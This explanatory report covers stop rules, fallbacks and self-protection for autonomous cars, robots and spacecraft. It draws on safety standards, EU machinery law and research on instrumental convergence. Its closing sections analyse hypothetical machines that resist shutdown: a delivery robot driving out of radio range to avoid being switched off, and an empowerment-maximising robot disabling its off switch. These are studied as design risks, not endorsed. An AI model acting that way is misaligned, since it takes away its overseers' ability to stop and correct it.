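Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum level of safety for this condition. He thinks a car that waits for remote help should either keep moving safely or reach a genuine minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he says, it is arguably only a level 3 car. Almost any car with working brakes can stop where it is, so if that were always enough, a company could claim level 4 for a car that regularly needs people to rescue it.

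There is a reasonable case for allowing such stops. A stationary car can't drive into anyone, and a car that has lost its steering or most of its sensors may be unable to pull over safely. Waymo includes stopping in place among its options, and human drivers also stop in their lane when the engine fails. The Cruise crash is the best evidence for allowing these stops, because the woman would have suffered much less if the car had stayed where it was.

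But that crash doesn't really count against Smith's test, since a careful human driver would also have stayed still after hitting a pedestrian. In the blackout, though, most of the cars that stopped could presumably still steer, brake and see, and were only waiting for someone to confirm a decision. A human driver would have crossed the intersection carefully or pulled over, so Smith is right that such a stop shouldn't count as a successful fallback.

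A flat ban on stopping in a live lane would go too far, because it would push designers towards software that pulls over when it shouldn't. Regulators would do better to judge a stop by what the car could still do safely. For example, a lane stop could count as a minimal risk condition for a car that has lost all its steering motors, but not for one that is only requesting advice. Regulators would also need to consider how long the car stays there, since a stop that would be a nuisance for 20 seconds can block an ambulance if it lasts an hour.

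The risk of a stop also depends on how many cars stop at once. One Waymo car stopped in an intersection causes a small delay, but dozens can close a district's roads during an emergency. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that involve local officials and cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road. A US government advisory committee made a similar recommendation in late 2024. These plans address a danger that no definition based on a single car can cover, though they wouldn't settle the definition itself.

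### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can't be used to calculate coverage, because they mostly leave out the faults that cars handled correctly. Nine failures would give Tesla's software a coverage of 90% if it had met poor visibility 90 times, but 99.9999% if it had met poor visibility nine million times. The true number of failures is also larger than the nine that led to crashes, because a car that fails to notice glare on an empty road usually doesn't crash, and nobody reports it.

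Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark traffic lights is unusual because it is a count of successes. It doesn't give a success rate without a matching count of the cars that got stuck. If another 70 crossings had failed, the rate would be about 99%, and if another 700 had, it would be about 91%.

Most of the data also comes from the companies under investigation. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. This could be an honest record-keeping problem. Cruise, however, admitted in 2024 that it had given federal regulators a false report, which left out that its car had dragged the woman. Regulators learned about the dragging anyway because there was video of it. Many less serious incidents leave no such independent record.

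A recall doesn't show that the problem is solved either. Digital Trends points out that the share of cars updated shows only that the company delivered the update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to keep drivers more attentive while using Autopilot, an older assistance system. NHTSA then found crashes in cars that had the update and opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

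Testing a remedy by waiting for crashes takes a long time when crashes are rare, and the company will probably change the software again in the meantime. Regulators could learn more, and much sooner, by driving updated cars through artificial fog, glare and standing water on a closed track.

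## Where safety standards and mission rules rank the machine's own survival

Safety standards, machinery law and mission plans record engineers' advance decisions about how a machine should respond when something goes wrong, including whether it should protect itself, finish its task or stop.

### The stop that overrides everything else

Most industrial machines have a red emergency stop button, and ISO 13850 is the international standard for how it should work. The first edition (ISO 1996) required that the emergency stop "override all other functions in all operating modes". The 2015 edition keeps this rule, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015*. IDEC, which sells such buttons, quotes the standard's requirement that the function be "available and operational at all times". A machine therefore can't disable the button while it finishes a batch or cools an overheated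 part.

In practice, priority depends on the order in which a controller handles its inputs. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* tells engineers to give the emergency stop priority over all other commands and process it in every safety controller cycle. If a cycle takes 10 milliseconds, the controller checks the button 100 times a second, whatever else the machine is doing.

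The override must not impair equipment for freeing trapped people. If a press has closed on a worker's arm, the mechanism that opens the press has to keep working after somebody hits the emergency stop. The standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. These exceptions exist to protect people, and they don't allow a machine to ignore the stop to protect itself.

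iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an earlier edition, describes two permitted types of emergency stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then removes it. Designers choose between them by assessing the risks. A heavy spinning drum, for example, may stop much sooner if its motor can brake it than if it coasts.

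### Protective stops on factory robots

A factory robot also needs a protective stop, which works without anybody pressing a button, for example when a worker walks through a light curtain. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, and its 2025 edition sets a default reliability for each. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives performance level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop. A stop function must have fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours at level c, and fewer than one at level d.

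The emergency stop button has the weaker requirement, even though it overrides everything, because it is a backup. A light curtain may stop the robot dozens of times a day as somebody walks towards it, while the button matters mainly when other protection has failed or nobody foresaw the danger. Designers can depart from the default levels, but only after a more thorough risk assessment.

A protective stop can leave the motors powered. An annex to CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the European version of the standard, matches this stop to a legal category called the operational stop, in which the machine keeps its power but must monitor that it stays still. An arm holding a heavy part can then wait under power until a worker leaves.

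The new edition also adds a normal stop, for uses such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that this function should stop the robot without making it drop its load, and discourage people from using the emergency button for routine stops. A draft described in KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* required portable controls that can start a robot moving to have an emergency stop and a three-position enabling button. The robot moves only while the operator holds the button halfway down, so it stops if a startled operator lets go or clenches their hand.

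### Stopping autonomous machines under European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current machinery directive from 20 January 2027. It covers many robots but excludes ordinary road vehicles, military machines and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. Its stated aim is to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property.

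Under the Regulation, stop controls must have priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements if necessary. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

Some rules address machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. The control systems of these machines must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during learning. A robot that learned to ignore its stop signal because stopping reduced its output would break these rules.

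An autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless loader on a building site, must have a remote supervisory function where relevant. The supervisor can start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position only while they can see it and its working area, directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A loader that kept itself running by disconnecting its supervisor would defeat the purpose of this rule, which is to make operation depend on human oversight.

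The Regulation exempts travel from the general rules on stopping and sets separate requirements for braking and immobilisation. This is sensible because a loader moving down a slope can't safely stop by cutting all power. The machine must still be safe if the steering fails.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Even a fixed machine can be dangerous without power. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop after a safe shutdown of its air supply. A brake solves that problem, but it won't keep a walking robot upright. If a 1.7-metre robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. The Machinery Regulation requires that no moving part fall when the power fails, which seems hard to reconcile with a humanoid that collapses.

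Locking the joints doesn't help if the robot is walking, because its momentum carries it over its feet. To come to rest, it has to put a foot far enough ahead of its centre of mass. In a simple model with the centre of mass at a constant height $h$ and moving at speed $v$, that distance is

$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, with the centre of mass one metre up, the foot has to land about 48 centimetres ahead. The robot then has to bring its other foot alongside and lower itself. If each step takes half a second and crouching takes two seconds, a safe stop takes three seconds of power, sensing and balance control.

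This is a category 1 stop, but it depends on much more equipment than stopping a factory arm does. If it had to meet performance level d, the whole balancing system would have to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That is demanding, given how often Zhong's four-legged robot fell with a locked leg joint. Designers can reduce the harm from falls by making robots lighter with a lower centre of mass, or by keeping people out of reach of a falling robot.

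Existing standards don't cover these robots well. According to a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Workplaces are already using such machines, according to the same proposal as circulated by the manufacturing association MTA.

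ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025 and by June 2026 had begun consultation on a committee draft, which members can still change substantially. European standards bodies began a project to adopt the standard in January 2026, according to the German institute DIN.

The drafters propose to cover legged, wheeled and other mobile robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The standard would address all significant hazards in workplaces closed to the public, with a second part on integrating the robots into particular applications. It would not cover household robots. ISO's public summary doesn't include a stopping rule, such as a maximum time for a controlled stop. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a supplier in the drafting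 group, describes safety for machines that can lose stability as a challenge the group is working on. The group may not yet have agreed on an answer.

### Destroying a rocket to protect people

Engineers sometimes build the means of destroying a rocket into the rocket itself. A flight-termination system shuts down the engines or fires explosive charges if the rocket leaves its permitted path. A safety officer sends the command by radio, or an onboard computer uses position data to decide. Ariane 501 had such a system, which triggered when aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage.

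The decision depends on where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped at that moment. Suppose a rocket is 20 kilometres up, climbing at 600 metres per second and moving sideways at the same speed. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, it would land about 150 seconds later and 90 kilometres further on. The system therefore has to act when the predicted landing point approaches a town, while the rocket itself may still be tens of kilometres away.

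The termination system must work even if the rocket's guidance has failed, so engineers keep it independent. For the most dangerous launches, American rules require a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Proving this only by testing complete systems would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row, so engineers also rely on analysis, redundancy and tests of individual parts.

Even rockets that carry astronauts can have explosive charges on board. The Space Shuttle's solid boosters had them, and after *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a safety officer used them to destroy the two boosters, which were still flying.

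### Cassini's plunge into Saturn

NASA destroyed Cassini in September 2017 to protect two of Saturn's moons that might support life. The probe was running out of fuel, and without fuel operators could not have steered it. It might eventually have hit Enceladus or Titan, which have oceans under their surfaces, and contaminated them with microbes from Earth.

International guidelines for missions to Enceladus limit the chance of contaminating its ocean to 1 in 10,000. An uncontrolled craft can exceed this limit just by staying in orbit. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of contaminating the ocean each year, it would reach the limit in a century.

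In April 2017 engineers used Titan's gravity to put Cassini on a path that would end in Saturn's atmosphere even if they never corrected its course again. This made the disposal fail-safe, since a failed computer or a lost radio link could no longer prevent it.

Cassini sent measurements throughout its planned, destructive plunge. When the atmosphere began to turn the craft, its control system fired the thrusters harder and kept the antenna pointed at Earth for about 90 seconds.

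### The order these rules imply

No single document ranks all these priorities, but the rules are fairly consistent with one another. The first priority is preventing harm to people and, for some spacecraft, protecting other worlds from contamination. Obeying a valid order to stop comes next. An emergency stop overrides every ordinary function, but it must not create new dangers or keep people trapped. The machine's task and its hardware rank below both priorities. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics also put a robot's own protection last.

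Whether the task or the hardware comes first varies. Zhong's robot left objects unplaced to avoid falling, and a spacecraft in safe mode stops its observations to protect its equipment. During an orbit-insertion burn, however, the mission may be worth risking the engine. In each case people value the hardware according to what they need it for. NASA destroyed Cassini while its generators still worked because keeping the craft running was no longer worth the risk to Saturn's moons.

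### A stop command in the middle of a step

The ranking is harder to apply when a robot has to move in order to stop safely. If a worker presses the emergency stop while a humanoid robot is carrying a box and has one foot in the air, cutting the power immediately would obey the command fastest, but the robot might fall on somebody. Taking three seconds to crouch would be safer for people nearby and would also protect the robot from damage.

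The danger to people justifies the delay, but if the robot's arm is crushing somebody against a shelf, three more seconds of pressure would be unacceptable. In that case the robot should stop pushing at once while its legs keep balancing, and the worker must still have a way to free the trapped person. The Machinery Regulation allows this because it requires the emergency stop to halt the hazardous process, which may be only part of what the machine is doing.

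A controlled stop also relies on software that may have caused the emergency. Suppose cutting the power always makes the robot fall, and a fall injures somebody 5% of the time. Suppose also that a controlled stop is harmless if the balance software works, but injures somebody half the time if it doesn't. The controlled stop is then safer only if the chance of a balance-software fault is below 10%. That chance is probably below 10% at the end of a shift, but it may not be after an emergency stop, because people press the button when a robot is behaving strangely.

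A reasonable design would therefore use a controlled stop but limit its length with a separate timer, which cuts the power after three seconds regardless of the balance software. Letting the software extend that limit to avoid damaging the robot would rank the hardware above a valid stop command. The robot could still fall on somebody when the power is cut, for example if it is on a staircase. Letting the software override the timer in such cases would prevent some injuries, but a fault in the same software could then keep a dangerous robot running. The general ranking doesn't settle which risk is greater, so designers need evidence about how often each occurs.

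### Whether products obey the rules

Under European law, a product made to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. ISO 10218 gained this status under the old directive in September 2026. But a robot that is presumed to comply can still have a wiring mistake. Under Schneider Electric's instructions, for example, the engineer installing the controller is responsible for adding a check for short circuits between the two channels of an emergency stop. If the engineer forgets, the machine may fail to stop even though its button is approved.

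Measurements are better evidence, and ISO 10218-1 includes a mandatory annex on measuring a robot's stopping time and distance. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour to record safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. These records could show how the machines respond to real stop commands, but the Regulation lets authorities obtain them on a reasoned request and doesn't provide for their publication.

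A system can also carry out its command without achieving the rule's purpose. On the first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket in April 2023, the rocket went out of control and its termination system fired the explosive charges, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. American regulators had licensed the flight, and SpaceX had to improve the termination system and requalify it before the next one.

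## The case for building machines to protect themselves

Safety rules put a machine's survival below human safety and valid orders to stop, but they leave open how hard it should try to protect itself within those limits. Some effort is practical because robots are expensive, a broken one can't do its job, and one that blunders into danger may also hurt people. Some researchers go further and argue that a machine needs something to lose before it can have goals of its own, or that keeping its options open is a good general guide to action.

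### Asimov's third law

Isaac Asimov included self-protection in his three laws of robotics, which first appeared in the short story "Runaround" (1942). The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to "protect its own existence" unless that conflicts with the other two. The third law suits a machine that someone owns and uses for work, because a robot that walks off a ledge loses its owner money and can't do its job.

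Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's stories as thought experiments about design and looks for conflicts between the laws. In "Runaround", engineers on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. A danger near the pool could destroy the robot, and its makers have strengthened its third law, which requires it to protect itself, because the robot was expensive. The weak order draws it towards the pool while the strengthened law drives it away, so it ends up circling.

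A simple model shows why. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength $a$, and the danger pushes it away with a strength $b/r$ at a distance of $r$ metres. The two balance at

$$r = \frac{b}{a}$$

If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 100, the robot stops approaching at 50 metres. The danger makes it retreat if it gets closer, and the order makes it return if it moves further away, so it can only circle the pool at that distance. A firmer order, with $a$ at 4, would bring it to 25 metres but never to the pool. In the story, one of the engineers ends the deadlock by putting himself in danger so that the first law applies.

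The robot circles because its makers gave the laws adjustable strengths. If the second law always outranked the third, the robot would walk into the danger and perhaps be lost because of a casual remark. Clarke points out that the laws don't favour any class of people, not even the robot's owner. Read literally, they would let a passer-by order an expensive robot to dismantle itself.

Asimov's later novels address this by strengthening the third law on some worlds, so that a robot obeys an order to destroy itself only for a good reason. That protects the owner's property, but it lets the robot judge whether the reason is good enough, which is the most serious objection to the third law. Clarke expects the law to make old robots resist destruction. Under the original ranking, they would resist only if nobody had ordered them to submit, but a robot with a strengthened third law might resist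 even when ordered to submit.

Adding more laws doesn't solve the problem. Clarke identifies further laws that the stories imply, such as one requiring robots to perform their programmed duties, for a total of seven. Going from three laws to seven raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to 21. A single law can also conflict with itself, as when two people give opposite orders.

### Self-protection with a handover

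In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, proposed replacing all three of Asimov's laws. They objected that his laws make the robot responsible for safety, whereas legally a robot is a product and the people who make and use it are responsible. Their third law would still give a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as control passes smoothly between it and the people it works with.

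Murphy and Woods consider a robot without the autonomy to protect itself a hazard because its operator often can't react in time. They compare a remote-controlled robot to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot, for example, may be tired or distracted and sees the scene through a delayed video link. Suppose the video arrives half a second late, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another half second to reach the robot. At one metre per second, the robot travels 2.5 metres before it responds to a hole that has just come into view. If a sensor on the robot triggered the brakes in 0.05 seconds, the robot would travel 5 centimetres before it started braking.

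They add that engineers have known since the 1960s how to make a robot refuse a dangerous movement unless the operator explicitly insists. They suspect that manufacturers leave this out because it needs extra sensors, which overconfident customers won't pay for. They also criticise robots that have no built-in response to losing their radio link. A robot that drives on without its operator endangers anybody in its way, so stopping protects people as well as the robot. Refusing to enter floodwater also protects both people and the machine, but Waymo's recalled cars didn't reliably do it.

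Murphy and Woods also want robots to respond to people according to their roles. A robot could ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. This would solve the problem of the passer-by, provided the robot can identify each person's role.

The weak point is the handover to a human. Drivers in Waymo's 2012 test stopped watching the road, and an operator who trusts a robot to look after itself may also stop paying attention. A falling humanoid may hit the floor half a second after its software detects the fall, which leaves no time for a handover. Murphy and Woods accept that people can't always have complete control, and cite aircraft software that stops pilots from overriding certain protective commands. But a robot that acts alone in an emergency also decides when an emergency has begun. Designers can limit this discretion by specifying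 in advance which events trigger the protective behaviour and how long it may last.

### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio go much further, arguing that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask "whose goals?" A delivery robot's goals, for example, come from its operator, and what happens to the parcel doesn't matter to the robot.

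Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a proposal to build a robot that can sense threats to its own existence. The model is homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature within the range it needs to live. The researchers expect the robot to develop feelings that guide it towards survival. They favour soft bodies, which can be full of sensors and register small injuries, because a robot with a hard shell can sense little damage until the shell cracks.

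Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a method that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, shows how a machine could learn from such internal states. Take a robot with an ideal battery charge $b^*$ and an ideal motor temperature $T^*$. The software measures how far the robot is from both:

$$D = |b - b^*| + |T - T^*|$$

The reward for each action is the amount by which it reduces $D$. Suppose the ideal charge is 80% and the ideal temperature is 40°C, and the robot is at 30% and 40°C, so $D$ is 50. Walking to the charger uses 2% of the charge and warms the motor by 5 degrees, which raises $D$ to 57 and earns a reward of −7. Charging to 80% while the motor cools brings $D$ to zero and earns 57. If the battery had started at 80%, the walk and the recharge together would have earned zero. The charger is valuable only when the robot needs it, as food is to a hungry animal, so nobody has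 to write a rule for when to recharge.

Learning algorithms usually count later rewards for less, multiplying each by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. The total reward then works out as

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right)$$

so the robot earns most by keeping its deviations small for as long as it runs.

This doesn't automatically give the robot a reason to stay switched on. If the rewards end when it is switched off, its total reward is the same as if its internal state had stayed fixed from then on. A robot in perfect balance therefore loses nothing by being switched off, although one with a low battery would do better to recharge first. The robot would have a strong reason to avoid being switched off if its designers scored switch-off as a large deviation from balance, which seems closer to what Man and Damasio intend.

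The mechanism also doesn't explain why the robot would feel anything. A thermostat keeps a variable near a target too, and a robot that tracks two variables and learns from them is more complicated but not obviously different in kind. Man and Damasio say today's robots lack feelings because their designers haven't given them a way to represent their internal states that would let them experience those states. The reward calculation represents the robot's internal states but doesn't make the robot experience them.

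If Man and Damasio are right, though, a robot built their way could suffer when its battery is low, and its owner would then wrong it by leaving it uncharged in a cupboard. An emergency stop, which now only interrupts work, might also harm the robot. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because it could cause suffering on a huge scale. Man and Damasio's proposal may be useful for studying feeling, but it is a poor reason to give a warehouse robot a stake in its own survival. An ordinary rule can make the robot recharge without creating a being that needs protection.

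### Keeping options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani want self-protection to follow from a more general aim. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) they propose that a robot should keep its "empowerment" high, meaning the range of outcomes that its actions can bring about and its sensors can detect. Formally, it is the greatest amount of information that the robot's choice of actions $A$ can carry about its later sensor readings $S$:

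$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

If the outcome of every action is certain, a robot's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes it can bring about. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. After two moves it can be on any of 13 squares, so its empowerment is 3.7 bits. If a fault leaves it able to move only forwards and backwards, it can reach five squares and its empowerment falls to 2.3 bits. If it is lying broken at the foot of a staircase, only one outcome is possible and its empowerment is zero. A robot that keeps its empowerment high will avoid stairs, flat batteries and dead ends without anyone listing them.

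Salge and Polani also apply the measure to people. Keeping a person's empowerment high means not injuring them or blocking their way, which serves roughly the same purpose as Asimov's first law. They replace the second law with the person's influence over the robot. An operator with a working off switch can choose between two states of the robot, which is one bit of influence.

The measure counts options regardless of whether anybody wants them, so a toddler's score rises when he gets hold of a box of matches. The robot's own options may also outweigh other people's. Suppose the grid robot predicts that its operator is about to switch it off. If it disables the switch, it keeps 3.7 bits of empowerment and the operator loses one bit of influence. With equal weights, disabling the switch scores higher. Designers could prevent this by always putting the operator's influence first, but they would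 then be ranking aims, as Asimov did. If most goals already give a machine a reason to keep running, as critics of self-preservation claim, making its range of options an explicit goal would strengthen that reason.

### Putting a price on damage

A more modest approach is to treat damage as a cost. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut across an icy yard, with a 1% chance of a fall that costs $5,000 to repair. The expected damage is

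$$0.01 \times \$5{,}000 = \$50$$

The robot should take the short cut if it saves more than $50 worth of time, and otherwise protect itself by going round.

This would also have kept the robot in "Runaround" from circling. A robot that compares whole plans fetches the selenium if it is worth more than the expected damage and otherwise stays away. If the two plans are equally good, it can pick one at random and stick to it.

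Switching a robot off causes no damage, so charging it for repairs gives it no reason to resist an order to switch off. Charging it for lost working time as well would give it a reason, because every hour switched off would then have a cost. Injuries to people don't belong in the same calculation, since a robot shouldn't accept a risk of falling on someone to save a few minutes. The calculation also depends on an accurate estimate of the probability of damage. If the true chance of a fall on the ice is 5%, the short cut has an expected cost of $250, and a robot that badly underestimates that chance will take it far too often.

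### Humanoids that learn to fall

Engineers already use something like these prices to train humanoid robots to fall, with weights in a reward function instead of dollars. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, set the weights according to how much a part costs to replace and how important it is. A newton of force counts 1,000 times as much on the head or hands as on the shins, and on the torso it counts half as much as on the shins. They trained a controller for the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree, and compared it with simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

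| Response to a fall | Average peak contact force | Average peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N m | 82% |
| Let the joints give way slowly (damping) | 3,138 N | 304 N m | 56% |
| Trained fall | 1,279 N | 132 N m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues emphasise that their controller cuts contact force by 68% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. The 59% cut compared with damping is a fairer measure, because damping is an easy alternative. On the real robot they measured impulse, the force added up over time, and found it 22% lower than with damping. The controller works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it wouldn't help much on stairs.

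The researchers' software, which has to trigger the protective fall, detects that the robot is falling about 0.41 seconds before impact. It misclassified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. At 50 checks a second, that would amount to nearly two false alarms a minute, each of which could make a stable robot drop to the floor. Ordinary walking should cause fewer, since the test data came from simulations that pushed, tripped or otherwise disturbed the robot. The software raised no false alarms in controlled pushes of the real robot.

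The choice of what to reward matters as much as the weights. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded a G1 robot for bracing with its arms. It learned to fall on straight arms, which would probably have broken the joints. When they penalised impacts and overloaded joints instead, the robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the force. Going limp scored worst on all three of their damage measures.

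In simulations for *Robot Crash Course*, a Disney Research study, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave a 16-kilogram robot's battery an importance weight of 5 and every other part a weight of 1. The 95th-percentile impact on the battery dropped from about 3,320 newtons to 810, and in most falls nothing hit the battery. The robot became slightly worse at landing in its user's chosen pose. The researchers suggest that users might one day raise the weight of a part that is close to wearing out. An estimate of the part's remaining useful life would then directly change how the robot falls.

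Padding also protects robots from falls. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that stays soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. The padded robot got through more than 30 hard falls without visible damage, whereas one or two seriously damaged it without padding. The researchers also trained the robot to land on its padded parts, but these figures are for the padding alone. Several of them work for EngineAI, a robot company.

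If a robot can fall with little damage, it can respond to an emergency stop by falling when it is unlikely to stop upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 robot to stop upright, along with software that estimates whether it still can. The software estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and separately estimates danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. If either estimate is unfavourable in any of the last few readings, the robot falls with its joints damped instead of trying to stay upright. In 179,650 simulated starts from recorded human movements, the stopping controller succeeded 96.4% of the time, though its success rate dropped at speeds between 2 and 3 metres per second.

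The judging software is very cautious. It approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures refer to those same starts, it approved about 113,000 of the 173,000 stops that would have succeeded, and would have made the robot fall in the other 60,000. That is about ten unnecessary falls for each failed stop it prevented. On repair costs alone, this makes sense only if a failed stop does about eleven times as much damage as a deliberate fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate switch by training one controller to keep the robot balanced, soften its falls and get it up again.

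If falls cost less to repair, robots may also fall more often. If training and padding cut the repair bill from $5,000 to $1,000, the expected cost of taking the icy short cut drops from $50 to $10, and the robot should take it more often. Meng and colleagues expect their controller to encourage bolder experiments for the same reason. But a lower repair bill doesn't reduce the harm to a bystander, and the rewards that Meng, Shi and Strauch used count only damage to the robot. A robot could therefore learn to protect its head by rolling into somebody's legs. Wang's padding does reduce the danger to others. It cut the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals, and the pressure on a punchbag struck by the robot's arm from 19.4 to 8.0. But a 42-kilogram machine can still knock a person down, so designers have to limit how often it falls near people, even if each fall costs little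 to repair.

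## The case against self-preservation as a goal

A robot can have a reason to keep itself running even if nobody designed it to, because it can't do most jobs while switched off. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while unplugged, so software that picks whatever leads to the most chess will favour staying plugged in.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 for finishing its round and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that its operator will switch it off first. The robot could prevent this by driving out of radio range, a detour that lowers its score by 0.02. Its expected score is 0.90 if it stays on its route and 0.98 if it takes the detour. A program that picks the option with the higher expected score will take the detour, even though its instructions include nothing about survival.

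The incentive depends on how likely the robot is to be switched off. If the chance is only 1%, leaving things alone scores 0.99 on average, and the detour isn't worth taking. The incentive also disappears once the round is finished. It is much stronger for a robot that scores 1 for every round it ever completes. If that robot would otherwise complete 5,000 more rounds, a 1% chance of being switched off for good lowers its expected total by 50.

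### What Turner's theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to establish mathematically how widely this reasoning applies. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. Being switched off is a state the machine can never leave.

Suppose a robot can stay indefinitely in any of four states: switched off, parked at its charger, or waiting in one of two aisles. Each state has a different reward, and the robot is designed only to maximise its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of them, and the robot does best by avoiding it in the other 18. If there were 99 other states it could stay in, it would do best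 by avoiding being switched off in 99% of the arrangements.

The theorems extend this kind of counting to larger environments, including ones where actions have uncertain results. Here, a state's power is roughly the average score a machine could achieve from there across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that is switched off has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3.

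The proofs assume that the machine always acts optimally and can observe the whole state of its world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the world. By "most" reward functions they mean most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally, though they acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that machines acting optimally would gather resources at the expense of others.

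In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that the count depends on how the modeller defines the states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the machine can move around in but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favour entering the network. In the warehouse example, if the model had 1,000 different ways of being switched off, being off would get the highest reward in 1,000 of every 1,003 arrangements, even though the robot itself would be unchanged.

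Thorstad also points out that a machine acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what it might have done under others. This is a good objection to using the theorems to predict what machines will do. But it offers little reassurance about a robot that earns a point per delivery, because Omohundro's arithmetic applies directly to that reward, without a theorem about most other rewards.

Turner now thinks the paper's focus on optimal behaviour is misleading and that it wrongly treats reward as what a trained machine aims for. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the machine, which may end up with some other aim. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, his sequel with Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumptions of optimal behaviour and full observation. Its results depend instead on whether changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the machine's choices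 towards different outcomes. Turner considers this more applicable to real training, though it still concerns tendencies across many settings rather than the behaviour of a particular robot.

### Whether a useful means is worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that survival would be useful to a machine from the claim that the machine would rationally pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if the detour lowered the delivery robot's score by 0.15 instead of 0.02, taking the detour would score 0.85, and the robot would do better to accept the risk of being switched off.

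Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational machine would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would be somewhat biased towards keeping its desires and towards actions that leave less to chance or lead to more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival. For example, a machine might have to choose between ending a game safely and playing a round of Russian roulette, after which it would face the same choice again if it survived. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so a machine with random desires would probably play.

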